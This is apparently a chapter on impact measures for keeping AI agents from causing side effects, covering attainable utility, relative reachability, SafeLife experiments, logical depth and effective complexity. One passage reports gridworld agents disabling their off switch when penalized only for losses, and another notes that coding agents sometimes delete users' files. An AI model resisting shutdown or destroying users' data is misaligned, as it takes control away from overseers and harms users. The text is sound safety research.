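Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and afterwards did its best for that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

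penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Attainable utility preservation measures deviation by dividing the total change in the rewards the agent could attain by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total reward it could attain after doing nothing. This division makes the measure independent of the units of reward.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers in the vase and standing on the left of the room, and could earn 10 points for either. Breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of the first goal from 10 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the scaled penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Scuffing the dust changes neither value, so its penalty is 0. If the designer adds a third goal, also worth 10 points, of keeping the dust in its pattern, breaking the vase and scuffing the dust each receive a penalty of 10/30.

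Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for each state and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Some of those states differ only in their pattern of dust, so relative reachability counts losing access to any such pattern as damage. Attainable utility avoids this only if the designer chooses goals that do not depend on dust.

A measure based on randomly chosen goals can count scuffing the dust as just as damaging as breaking the vase. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's score on such a goal is the highest number among the states in which it can settle. In the vase example, breaking the vase reduces the choice from four states to two. The best of four random numbers is 0.8 on average and the best of two is 0.67, so the expected score falls by about 0.13.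 Scuffing the dust also reduces the choice from four states to two, so it lowers the expected score by the same amount.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends goals loosely related to the agent's surroundings. On a factory floor these might be cleaning and stacking pallets, and the designer would not have to list side effects or label them good or bad. For more advanced agents, the paper conjectures that almost any set of goals would work, because success at most goals depends on power. This is plausible for a factory's machines, which serve many purposes, but less so for the last copy of a poem, which gives nobody much power. Goals based on what people want would cover the poem, but the designer would then have to know what people want.

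Attainable utility also counts gains as well as losses, because an agent can gain by disabling its off switch. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can attain nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch raises the value it can attain for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Krakovna and colleagues observed the effect in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the measure was relative reachability or attainable utility, while agents penalized for any change did not.

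However, this measure penalizes repair as much as damage. A robot that mends the broken vase raises the value of the flower goal from 0 to 10, so it receives the same penalty as a robot that breaks the vase and lowers the value from 10 to 0. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

### Results in gridworlds

In the gridworld with the box, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer, safer route with every baseline. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated the training 20 times, and tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300. They kept the weight that did best on a score for safety and success that the agent never saw. A designer in the real world would have no such score, so these results show what each measure can do when the right weight is already known.

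Turner and colleagues compared seven agents on five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. The full version of attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five. Relative reachability failed with the off switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests if it treated both as attainable utility preservation does, so the comparison gives no evidence that measuring attainable goals works better than measuring reachable states.

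Turner and colleagues normally gave their agent 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. They conclude that the attainable values for different goals are correlated, since an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. If the values were unrelated, one would expect the agent to need a vast number of goals before one resembled "avoid side effects". But the test worlds had only dozens of states and contained nothing like dust. Nearly everything the agent could irreversibly change was something a person would want to protect, so the tests could not show whether the measure ignores noise.

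In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues justified the approach more clearly by arguing that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent receives a bonus based on how quickly it could complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state, and the bonus is averaged over the tasks. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus measures plain reversibility. To remove the incentive to interfere with other people, the agent gets credit only for tasks that would also have been possible had it done nothing. In a deterministic world, this version of the bonus produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

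They tested it on a vase, the box, and two versions of Sokoban in which the agent had to collect coins from among boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so after collecting one, an agent rewarded only for reversibility had no more reward to lose and pushed the boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
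|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

### From exact tables to learned estimates

The exact method keeps a table of the reachability of every state from every other, so a world of 1,000 states needs a million entries. Every state starts out marked as unreachable from any other. When the agent finds a new link by moving from one state to another, it updates every pair of states whose shortest route now runs through that link. The agent therefore receives no penalty for destroying an option it never discovered.

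Tables for attainable utility are smaller. With 30 goals and five possible actions, the table for the same world has 150,000 entries, and with five goals it has 25,000. The agent fills them in by Q-learning, a standard method that corrects its estimate of each action's value a little after every step. But no table could cover everyday surroundings, since a deck of cards alone has 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders.

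For larger worlds, researchers train neural networks to estimate reachability. The learned version in the table above uses two small networks, one that turns the present state into five numbers and one that does the same for the target state. The program combines the two sets into a single estimate. At each step it trains on ten targets drawn from 100 stored states. In a world with three boxes, where the exact method could not run, the learned version removed about two thirds of the side effects. But it broke a vase in about one in eight episodes, which the exact version never did.

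### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test out of Conway's Game of Life. Each square of the game's grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. These rules produce stable shapes, oscillating shapes, and patterns that spread chaotically.

SafeLife adds an agent that can move around and create or remove live squares next to it. It earns points for removing red squares or for building patterns in marked areas. Disturbing green patterns doesn't affect its score, but they are fragile and usually don't recover. Some levels also contain "spawners" that keep producing yellow squares at random, which soon grow back after a disturbance. A safe agent should learn to walk through the yellow squares and around the green ones. Each type of task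 has 100 fixed levels, generated by a program on a 26-by-26 grid.

Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and comparing it with a copy in which the agent never acted. For each version, they map how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.2, moving it five squares counts as 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell counts as 1.

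This score is a deviation measure, and it meets two of the requirements for a good one. Averaging over many steps removes most of the noise, and a short move counts for less than a loss. The score works because its designers know that green matters. They use it only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn only to avoid green.

Without any penalty, agents that built patterns on levels without spawners completed 48% of the task with a side-effect score of 0.35, where 1 is the most side effects the agent could have caused. Wainwright and Eckersley then tried a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. A penalty weight of 1 reduced the score to 0.21 and task completion to 42%, while a weight of 2 reduced them to 0.13 and 27%.

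Random growth made this penalty counterproductive. When agents had to remove red squares on levels with spawners, even a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 7% without making the agents any safer. Reachability is also difficult to use with spawners, because almost every state the agent visits is new and will never recur.

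### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random and collected 100,000 images of its surroundings. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each image into one number from which it could roughly reconstruct the image. That number became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. Finally, the agent trained on its real task for another 3.9 million steps with the penalty applied.

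On the easiest building task, the agent with the attainable utility penalty caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained the same way without a penalty, and it earned slightly more reward. On levels with spawners, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. The reduction was smaller on building levels with more green patterns, where it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward, and on levels where it had to remove red squares, where it caused about 75%. On both of these last tasks, where nothing moved by itself, the penalty for changed squares reduced side effects more than attainable utility did, but with spawners it usually left the agent with no reward.

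The advantage over counting changed squares comes from reversible actions. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from one state to another in k steps and back in k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between the two states by more than

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The limit is 4.7 out of a possible 33 when γ is 0.97, as in the experiments, and each direction takes five steps. The agent could therefore push crates out of its way with little penalty, whereas the simpler penalty applied to every displaced crate.

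It is less clear why a single goal should be enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the destruction. In a control experiment, they replaced the compressed number with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a blurred image. The agent did well with spawners, but on the other tasks it was only slightly safer than an agent without a penalty, or no safer. The content of the goal therefore evidently matters, which counts against the strongest form of their idea. Using four or eight goals also made the results worse, whereas using more goals improved them in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the agents trained on a greater variety of levels.

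The cost was modest. A training run took eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six for an agent without the penalty.

### Options and lost information

None of these test worlds contains a text or a file, and the exact definitions give a strange result for both. R(x; y) depends on the best possible policy for reaching y, whether or not anyone could find that policy. If the agent has encrypted a disk, the best policy for restoring the old files is to write them back bit by bit. This policy exists even if nobody remembers any of their contents. The undiscounted reachability of the old contents is therefore 1 both before and after the agent destroys the key, and the penalty is zero. Bennett's slow growth law, a theorem about logical depth, limits what a fast process is likely to make out of simple ingredients, but a policy that already contains the files avoids that limit.

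Under this definition, erasing a disk is no more damaging than shuffling a deck of cards, because the agent can still put either into any arrangement. By the same reasoning, a robot with a printing press could burn the only copy of a book without causing damage, because it could still print any text, including the book's.

Measuring what the agent could do given what it knows avoids this problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure* does this by averaging over what the agent expects to observe. A learned estimate does something similar, because an agent that has never seen the files will not learn to restore them. But the penalty then depends on the agent's knowledge, not the owner's. If the agent secretly keeps a copy of the key, it loses no abilities, even though the owner can no longer open the files. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that it uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in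 for people's, partly because people's abilities are so complicated to define.

This difference matters for coding agents built on language models, which sometimes overwrite or delete their users' files. Such an agent can nearly always write to the file again, but it can restore the old contents only if a copy survives somewhere. Whether it can undo the harm therefore depends on what information remains, not on the agent's range of movement.

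### Verdicts on the six changes

The first two columns of the table use exact, undiscounted reachability. They assume that states describe whole objects and room temperature, that each copy of the book is either whole or burned, and that the agent has no printing press. The last column assumes that the auxiliary goals include reading the book, playing cards, using the room and opening the files, and that the agent has not memorized or copied anything.

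| Change | Reversibility | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | 1 | 0.5 | High |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | 1 | 0.5 | Close to zero |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | 0 | 0 | Zero |
| Moving furniture | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Warming the air by one degree | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | 0 | 0 | High |

Unlike entropy, both reachability measures handle the deck, the furniture and the air correctly. Discounting would add a small penalty for the furniture, as a designer might want. But both measures give the two books the same score, because burning any one copy makes half of the states unreachable, however many other copies exist. Grouping states by whether the text survives anywhere would correct this. The score for burning one copy in a thousand would fall to zero, the score for burning the only copy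 would stay at 0.5, and the disk would still score zero.

Attainable utility matches common judgement on all six changes, but only because someone chose goals that involve reading the book and opening the files. Without the goal of reading the book, burning its only copy would incur no larger a penalty than burning a blank notebook.

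## Logical depth: how long an object takes to compute

The logical depth of an object is roughly the number of steps a computer takes to produce it from a near-shortest description. Bennett proposed it in the 1980s as a measure of organized complexity. Unlike attainable utility, logical depth is a property of the object itself, so it does not depend on anyone's choice of goals. Both simple and random objects have low depth, which Aaronson and colleagues require of any measure of interesting structure.

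### Evidence of a long history

Some inert objects, such as a fossil or a book, could hardly exist without a long history. Bennett compares a fossil with glass smashed by a hammer. The broken surfaces match each other in enormous detail, but a single blow produced them all. The fossil is plausible only as the result of a long evolution, so Bennett calls it deep and the broken glass shallow.

Bennett treats each program that outputs an object as a possible explanation of how the object arose. Shorter programs are more plausible because they assume less, so the running time of the shortest program is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

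This history can be much shorter than the real one. The isotopes in a rock may show that it solidified billions of years ago, but the rock is shallow because so little has happened to it that a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives a book on number theory as an example of a deep object. Its Kolmogorov complexity is very low because all its theorems follow from a few definitions, but deriving them takes a long time.

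### Two parameters

Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. In other words, every explanation in which the object arises quickly contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

A closely related version uses probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that a computer running a random program outputs x and halts, and let P_d(x) be the probability that it does so within d steps. Then x is d-deep with s bits of significance if

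P_d(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ˢ

With 20 bits of significance, the odds against a quick origin are about a million to one.

Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simpler definition:

depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program for x that is at most K(x) + c bits long

Here c is the significance level, the number of bits by which a program may exceed the shortest and still count.

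Depth needs both a time and a significance level. If programs of any length counted, nothing would be deep, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it. If only the very shortest program counted, depth would depend on accidents. Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has three programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 500 | 10¹² |
| Slightly longer | 520 | 10⁹ |
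| Prints the string directly | 10,050 | 10⁴ |

The depth of this string is 10¹² at a significance level of 0 and 10⁹ at a level of 20. It falls to 10⁴ only at a level of 9,550. *On the logical depth function* (2013) proves that slight changes in level can cause large changes in depth, so a figure for an object's depth means little without the level.

### Zeros, coin tosses and the digits of π

A string of a million zeros is shallow. Its shortest program is a loop that prints a zero a million times, and running the loop takes little longer than writing out the string.

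A million coin tosses are shallow for a different reason. They are incompressible, so a program that contains the whole string and prints it is close to the shortest possible, and that program runs quickly.

The second million decimal digits of π look just as random, and writing them out takes about 3.3 million bits. But a short program can compute π, discard the first million digits and print the next million. The program that prints the digits directly is therefore compressible by more than 3 million bits, so it doesn't count at any ordinary significance level. The remaining candidates are short programs that have to do the arithmetic. Bennett says only that these digits may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a much faster short program. But an ordinary computer can now compute them within about a second, so they are much less deep than a fossil.

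Bennett does give a string that is provably deep. For a length N of at least a few thousand bits, a program simulates every computation that runs for fewer than 2ᴺ steps, then prints the first N-bit string that these computations produce with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string exists because probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2ᴺ possible strings can reach that threshold. The program is short, since it needs only N and some fixed instructions. The string therefore has a high probability when time is unlimited and a tiny one within 2ᴺ steps, which makes it deep by definition. No physical computer could run this program, since for N = 5,000 it would have to simulate computations of up to 10¹⁵⁰⁵ steps.

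### The slow growth law

Bennett's main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The proof for deterministic processes is short. Suppose a program q turns x into y in t steps, and y is d-deep with s bits of significance.

1. Take any program p that computes x in fewer than d − t steps.
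2. Running p and then q computes y in fewer than d steps.
3. Since y is deep, this combined program is compressible by at least s bits.
4. Anyone who has the combined program can recover p by cutting off q. So p is compressible by at least s bits minus the length of q and a small constant.
5. This is true of every p that is fast enough, so x is itself (d − t)-deep, with slightly less significance than y.

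For example, suppose y is 10¹⁵-deep with 10,000 bits of significance, and a 1,000-bit program computed it from x in a billion steps. Then x was already almost 10¹⁵-deep, with about 9,000 bits of significance, so the process could not have created the depth.

If the process also uses coin tosses, their results become part of the combined program. Random bits are very unlikely to be compressible, so the chance that they supply k bits of the missing significance is about 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

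Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, give a more direct proof for infinite sequences. They compare P(x) with the probability r(x) that some computable rule assigns to the same string. In a deep sequence, P(x)/r(x) grows without limit for every such rule as x takes in more of the sequence. For any computable process F that could have produced a given output from only finitely many inputs, they construct a new rule r′ such that

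P(F(x)) / r′(F(x)) ≤ C · P(x) / r(x)

where C is a constant. The new rule gives each output the total probability that r gives to all the inputs leading to it. Processing a string can therefore increase the ratio by at most a constant factor.

Bienvenu and Porter also prove that a random process, however long it runs, has zero probability of computing an infinite sequence that is deep for every computable time limit, though the probability is above zero for a single fixed time limit. This fits Bennett's picture of evolution, in which a slow process involving chance can produce objects that no fast process could.

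### What the law implies for damage

An agent can destroy depth very quickly. Overwriting a disk with zeros takes one pass, and the result is shallow whatever the disk held before. By the slow growth law, no fast process can then make the deep contents again if everything left to work with is shallow. A designer could therefore define the deviation measure as the fall in depth from the baseline state to the actual state:

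d(s, b) = max(depth(b) − depth(s), 0)

Exact reachability gave erasing a disk a penalty of zero because the best policy could write the old files back bit by bit. The slow growth law accounts for the length of that policy. A policy that contains the files is about as long as they are, and step 4 of the proof subtracts that length from the significance. The law then sets no useful limit on how quickly the disk can be restored, which is correct because an agent with a backup can restore it quickly.

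Depth also measures a kind of loss that Kolmogorov complexity does not. Suppose an agent deletes the results of a month-long simulation but keeps the program and its input. No information is lost, because the program can produce the results again, but that will take another month. If no short program could have produced the results faster, they are deep, and their depth measures the computational work that the owner has lost.

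The timing of the penalty can be a problem because depth may not fall as soon as the damage is done. When a conference participant asked Bennett about the complexity of a bacterial culture after the bacteria have died, he replied that it is probably still deep immediately afterwards. It becomes shallow only once the bacteria have decayed into carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances. A measurement taken only just after the killing would miss most of the damage, so the agent would have to forecast the decay.

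The burned-book puzzle also arises for depth, because a computer could run the exact state of the smoke and ash back to the intact book. Simulating ten minutes of physics is fast compared with computing the history that a deep book implies, so by the slow growth law the exact smoke and ash are almost as deep as the book. Bennett's essay describes the same effect in a reversible cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. An automaton that starts from a simple pattern becomes deeper at first, and becomes shallow again only after a time comparable to its recurrence time, the immense period after which a closed system returns close to an earlier state. As with entropy, someone must therefore apply a coarse-graining before depth can fall within any period that matters to people.

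### Copies, padding and noise

In his essay, Bennett counts it as an advantage that depth hardly changes when someone copies an object, pads it with zeros or random digits, or passes it through a noisy channel. Making a thousand copies of a book adds only a short loop to the program that generates it. So depth, unlike a count of broken vases, doesn't assign separate value to each copy.

The same property makes depth a poor measure of large losses. If an agent destroys 999 of a thousand copies, the depth of the collection stays almost the same. A single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history, so an agent could kill nearly every living thing and leave the Earth almost as deep as before. A penalty based on depth therefore fails the requirement that it grow in proportion to the loss.

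Noise mainly reduces the significance of an object's depth. Suppose a book takes 8 million bits to write out and its shortest description is 2 million bits. The program that prints it directly is then compressible by 6 million bits, so the book's depth can have at most 6 million bits of significance. If an agent scrambles enough letters to raise the shortest description to 5 million bits, the limit falls to 3 million. The book may be unreadable, but a designer who requires 100 bits of significance could find no change in its depth. The designer could instead fix the time d and penalize the loss of significance. This would penalize the scrambling, but still not the loss of copies.

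Depth also spreads easily. At the conference, Bennett held up a beer-can pull-tab that he had found on the ground. The tab is worthless, but it is so unlikely to exist without a civilization that it probably made the ground "nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer". Asked how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett said the Alhambra is deeper, "but maybe not much". He also suggested that "not much depth is ever destroyed", because deep objects contaminate their surroundings. If so, an agent penalized for destroying depth would receive only a small penalty for demolishing the palace and leaving some litter.

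The depth of a whole environment depends on how the depths of its parts combine. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta measures a system's depth by the average number of steps a parallel computer needs to generate a typical state of the system, rather than one particular state. A parallel computer has many processors working at once. The parallel depth of two independent systems taken together is the greater of their two depths, not the sum. If one book has a parallel depth of a million steps and the book beside it has 900,000, burning the second leaves the depth of the shelf unchanged.

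Machta prefers parallel depth because serial computing time grows with an object's size. As a rough illustration, he takes the Sun's mass as 10³⁰ kilograms and supposes that a simulation would have to cover a million years to reach a typical state. For the biosphere he uses 10²⁰ kilograms and a billion years. Multiplying mass by time gives 10³⁶ for the Sun and 10²⁹ for the biosphere, so by this measure sterilizing the Earth would remove only a ten-millionth of the solar system's total. Parallel depth would fall from a billion years to a million, which reflects the loss much better. But it would not fall at all if an equally deep part of the biosphere survived.

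### Patterns that form quickly

Aaronson and colleagues object that a short, fast program can produce very complicated behaviour. They give the examples of Conway's Game of Life, which has only a few rules, and cream spreading through coffee in long tendrils. Such patterns need not take long to compute, so running time may be a poor measure of their complexity. They also point out that it is even less clear how to estimate depth in practice than how to estimate sophistication, which measures the size of an object's regularities. Antunes and colleagues show that sophistication and depth are closely related.

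The objection matters less for damage than for complexity in general. If a short program can quickly produce a pattern, such as an intricate screensaver, anyone who has the program can replace the pattern after an agent destroys it, so the loss is no great harm.

This problem is more serious when the pattern depends on chance. A particular swirl of cream is shallow because a fast program can produce it from its random details, but nobody can recreate those details after the swirl has gone. The same is true of a list of passwords or a century of rainfall measurements. The slow growth law limits how quickly depth can return but does not determine whether particular information can return, so depth gives little protection to records whose value lies in unpredictable facts.

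Depth also does not distinguish one deep object from another. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose results look random. The complex objects in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be about as deep as ours. Depth therefore reflects how much history an object implies, not which history. An agent could overwrite the only copy of one novel with a second copy of an equally deep one and receive almost no penalty.

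### Which computer counts the steps

Changing the computer can alter running times far more than it alters Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett's example is a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate what another does in t. If two objects have depths of 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ on the faster machine, their depths on the slower one might be about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, so the difference between them would grow from 9 × 10⁹ steps to about 10²⁰. A penalty based on the logarithm of depth would be more stable, because squaring the time only doubles its logarithm.

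The choice of machine also shifts the significance. A participant asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that such a machine could not fairly be called simple, though using it would change complexities by at most the information content of the genome. For ordinary machines, the shift is typically a few thousand bits. Depth is therefore reasonably robust for a long text but has little meaning for a shuffled deck, whose order takes only 226 bits to specify.

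*Quantum information science and complex quantum systems* gives an example in which the type of computer matters even more. A short program can list the prime factors of large numbers. If no fast classical factoring method exists, as most researchers expect, the program runs very slowly on an ordinary computer, so the list is deep. The same list is shallow for a quantum computer, which could factor the numbers quickly. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) concludes that classical and quantum depth agree in general only if ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

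That paper proposes causal depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Causal depth stays the same when independent steps are reordered, which removes one arbitrary feature of serial computing time, but it still depends on which basic operations the designer allows. Parallel depth has a similar weakness. Machta acknowledges that if parallel computers could greatly speed up every feasible simulation, no system that computers can feasibly simulate would have much depth. Most experts doubt that such speedups are possible, but nobody has proved that they aren't.

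### What an agent could prove

Logical depth is uncomputable, but an object can in principle be proved deep. The proof involves running every sufficiently fast program, finding those that output the object, and exhibiting a shorter description of each. This takes exponential work, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. No general method can prove that an object is shallow, because that requires showing that some fast program for it has no much shorter description. Even if a file looks random, it can't be ruled out that a short program produced it by running for a very long time.

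An agent that had to prove an object shallow before destroying it would therefore never act. Requiring proof of depth before sparing an object would protect almost nothing, because even a 1,000-bit file has more possible programs than anyone could run.

Knowing how an object arose makes the problem easier. Bennett points out that if a computer can simulate the process in t steps, the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t, because of the slow growth law. An agent that has watched someone shuffle cards or toss coins can therefore be confident that the outcome is shallow, but it can't be confident of this for a file of unknown origin.

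Researchers have also replaced the universal computer with weaker machines. *Feasible Depth* defines one version of depth with finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and another with programs that run in polynomial time. In both versions, simple and random sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds. But finite-state depth reflects only the patterns that very simple machines can find, so it may miss much of the structure in a book.

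### Verdicts on the six changes

The table assumes a coarse-graining that removes the exact motion of molecules. The middle column gives the change in depth of the altered object alone, and the last column gives the change for a building that contains people, furniture and other books.

| Change | Depth of the object | Depth of the building |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | Falls | Almost unchanged |
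| Burning one of a thousand copies | Falls by the same amount | Unchanged |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Moving furniture | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Warming the air by one degree | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |

All three harmless changes leave depth nearly the same, as they should. The deck is shallow before and after the shuffle. The air is close to equilibrium at either temperature, so a simulation can reach a typical state quickly without following the room's history. Moving the furniture takes a short description and little computing in either direction, so by the slow growth law it can't add or remove much depth.

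The two books show a conflict over how much to include when measuring depth. If we measure only the burned object, its depth is the same whether or not other copies exist. Measuring the whole building takes other copies into account, but so many other things there carry evidence of the same civilization that losing the only copy, like losing a duplicate, barely changes the building's depth. The loss would change it a lot only if the book were by far the deepest thing in the building.

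Logical depth fails most clearly on the encrypted disk. A short program containing the right key could quickly turn the encrypted data back into the original files. The slow growth law requires only that such a program exists, even if nobody knows the key. So if the original files were deep, the encrypted data must be almost as deep, at a significance level lower by about the length of the key and the decryption program. But the owner has no way to find the key and has therefore lost the files. Relative depth, which measures how long it takes to compute one object given another, comes closer to describing that loss.

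## Effective complexity: how much of an object is regularity

Logical depth is a running time, whereas effective complexity is a length in bits. It is the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2004), in *Effective Complexity*, argue that no other single quantity comes as close to what people ordinarily mean by complexity. A designer could define the deviation measure as the fall in effective complexity from the baseline state to the actual state:

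d(s, b) = max(EC(b) − EC(s), 0)

The agent would then pay for destroying regularities but not for changing noise.

Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, illustrates the split with a record of astronomical observations. A short description of the record states the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation in one part and lists the measurement errors in the other. Effective complexity counts only the first part, however long the list of errors is.

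### A theory of the data

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turn this idea into an exact definition. They imagine a scientist who has one string of data, x, and wants to guess the process that produced it. The scientist's theory is an ensemble, meaning a probability distribution over strings. A good theory E should be simple, so K(E), the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, should be small. It should also narrow down the outcomes, so its Shannon entropy H(E) should be small too. A theory that gives equal probability to a billion different sets of physical laws is simple, but it explains little because it leaves so much open. The sum of the two quantities is the theory's total information:

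Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

This is roughly the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome by first stating the theory and then picking the outcome from those the theory allows.

The data must also be a typical outcome of the theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A thousand tosses then have an entropy of 469 bits, and a sequence with 900 heads has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. A sequence with only 500 heads has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁷³⁷, so this coin is a poor theory of that sequence. In general, x is typical of E if

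E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ))

where δ is a small number that allows some leeway.

With no leeway, a theory of which x is typical cannot have total information much below K(x), because the theory and the choice of x within it together describe x. One theory always comes close to K(x), namely the one that gives x probability 1 and everything else probability 0. Its entropy is zero, but it only repeats the data. Ay and colleagues therefore count every theory whose total information is within a tolerance Δ of K(x) as good, and they take the simplest of these:

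EC(x) = the smallest K(E) such that x is typical of E and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ

Suppose x is a string recording a million coin tosses. Any theory of x has to include the string's length, which takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. The comparison of three possible theories below leaves out a few fixed instructions.

| Theory | Complexity, in bits | Entropy, in bits | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
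| Only x itself | 1,000,020 | 0 | 1,000,020 |
| Any million-bit string with the same first half as x | 500,020 | 500,000 | 1,000,020 |
| Any million-bit string | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |

All three are good theories, and the last is by far the simplest, so the effective complexity of x is about 20 bits. For a string of n coin tosses, it is about log n. A string of a million zeros also has an effective complexity of about 20 bits.

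Mixing order with noise does not raise effective complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider a random string followed by an equally long run of zeros. A good theory of this string is "any string of this length whose second half is all zeros", and describing that theory again takes only about log n bits. Effective complexity is high only when the regularities themselves need a long description.

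### Sophistication

In the 1970s Kolmogorov had proposed a similar split, using finite sets in place of probability distributions. Koppel later gave the resulting measure the name sophistication:

soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) such that S contains x and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

Here |S| is the number of members of the set S, K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and then halts, and c is the tolerance. A set is in effect an ensemble of equally probable members, so its entropy is log₂|S|.

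Antunes and colleagues note that effective complexity and sophistication differ by at most a multiple of log n, as long as their tolerances may differ by a similar amount. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, cites a proof that three ways of choosing the set give the same information to within logarithmic terms: looking for the shortest two-part description, the smallest set of a given complexity, or the set of which x is most typical. What follows therefore applies to both measures, except where small differences matter.

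The program that lists the set must halt. Without this condition, "all strings with complexity at most K(x)" would be a good set for every x. A short program can print these strings by running all programs of at most K(x) bits in parallel, but it never halts, because it has no general way to determine whether more strings will appear. If such programs were allowed, every string would have a sophistication of at most about log n, as Aaronson and colleagues point out.

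### Strings that are nearly all regularity

Ay and colleagues prove that every incompressible string of length n has an effective complexity of about log n or less, as in the coin-toss example. Most strings are incompressible, so most have low effective complexity. However, they also prove that for every n there is a string with effective complexity close to n.

Vereshchagin and Shen give a construction that shows what such strings are like. For strings of a million bits, it goes as follows:

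1. Take every set that has at most 2^600,000 members and a program of at most 300,000 bits.
2. There are fewer than 2^300,001 of these sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^900,001 strings. Some million-bit strings are therefore in none of them. Let u be the first of these in alphabetical order.
3. To find u, a program must know when all the sets are complete. It is enough to give it the program of at most 300,000 bits that runs longest before halting, and to wait for that program to stop. K(u) is therefore at most about 300,000 bits.
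4. Any set that contains u and has a program of at most 300,000 bits must have more than 2^600,000 members. Picking u out of it takes over 600,000 bits, about twice K(u), so the set is not a good theory of u.

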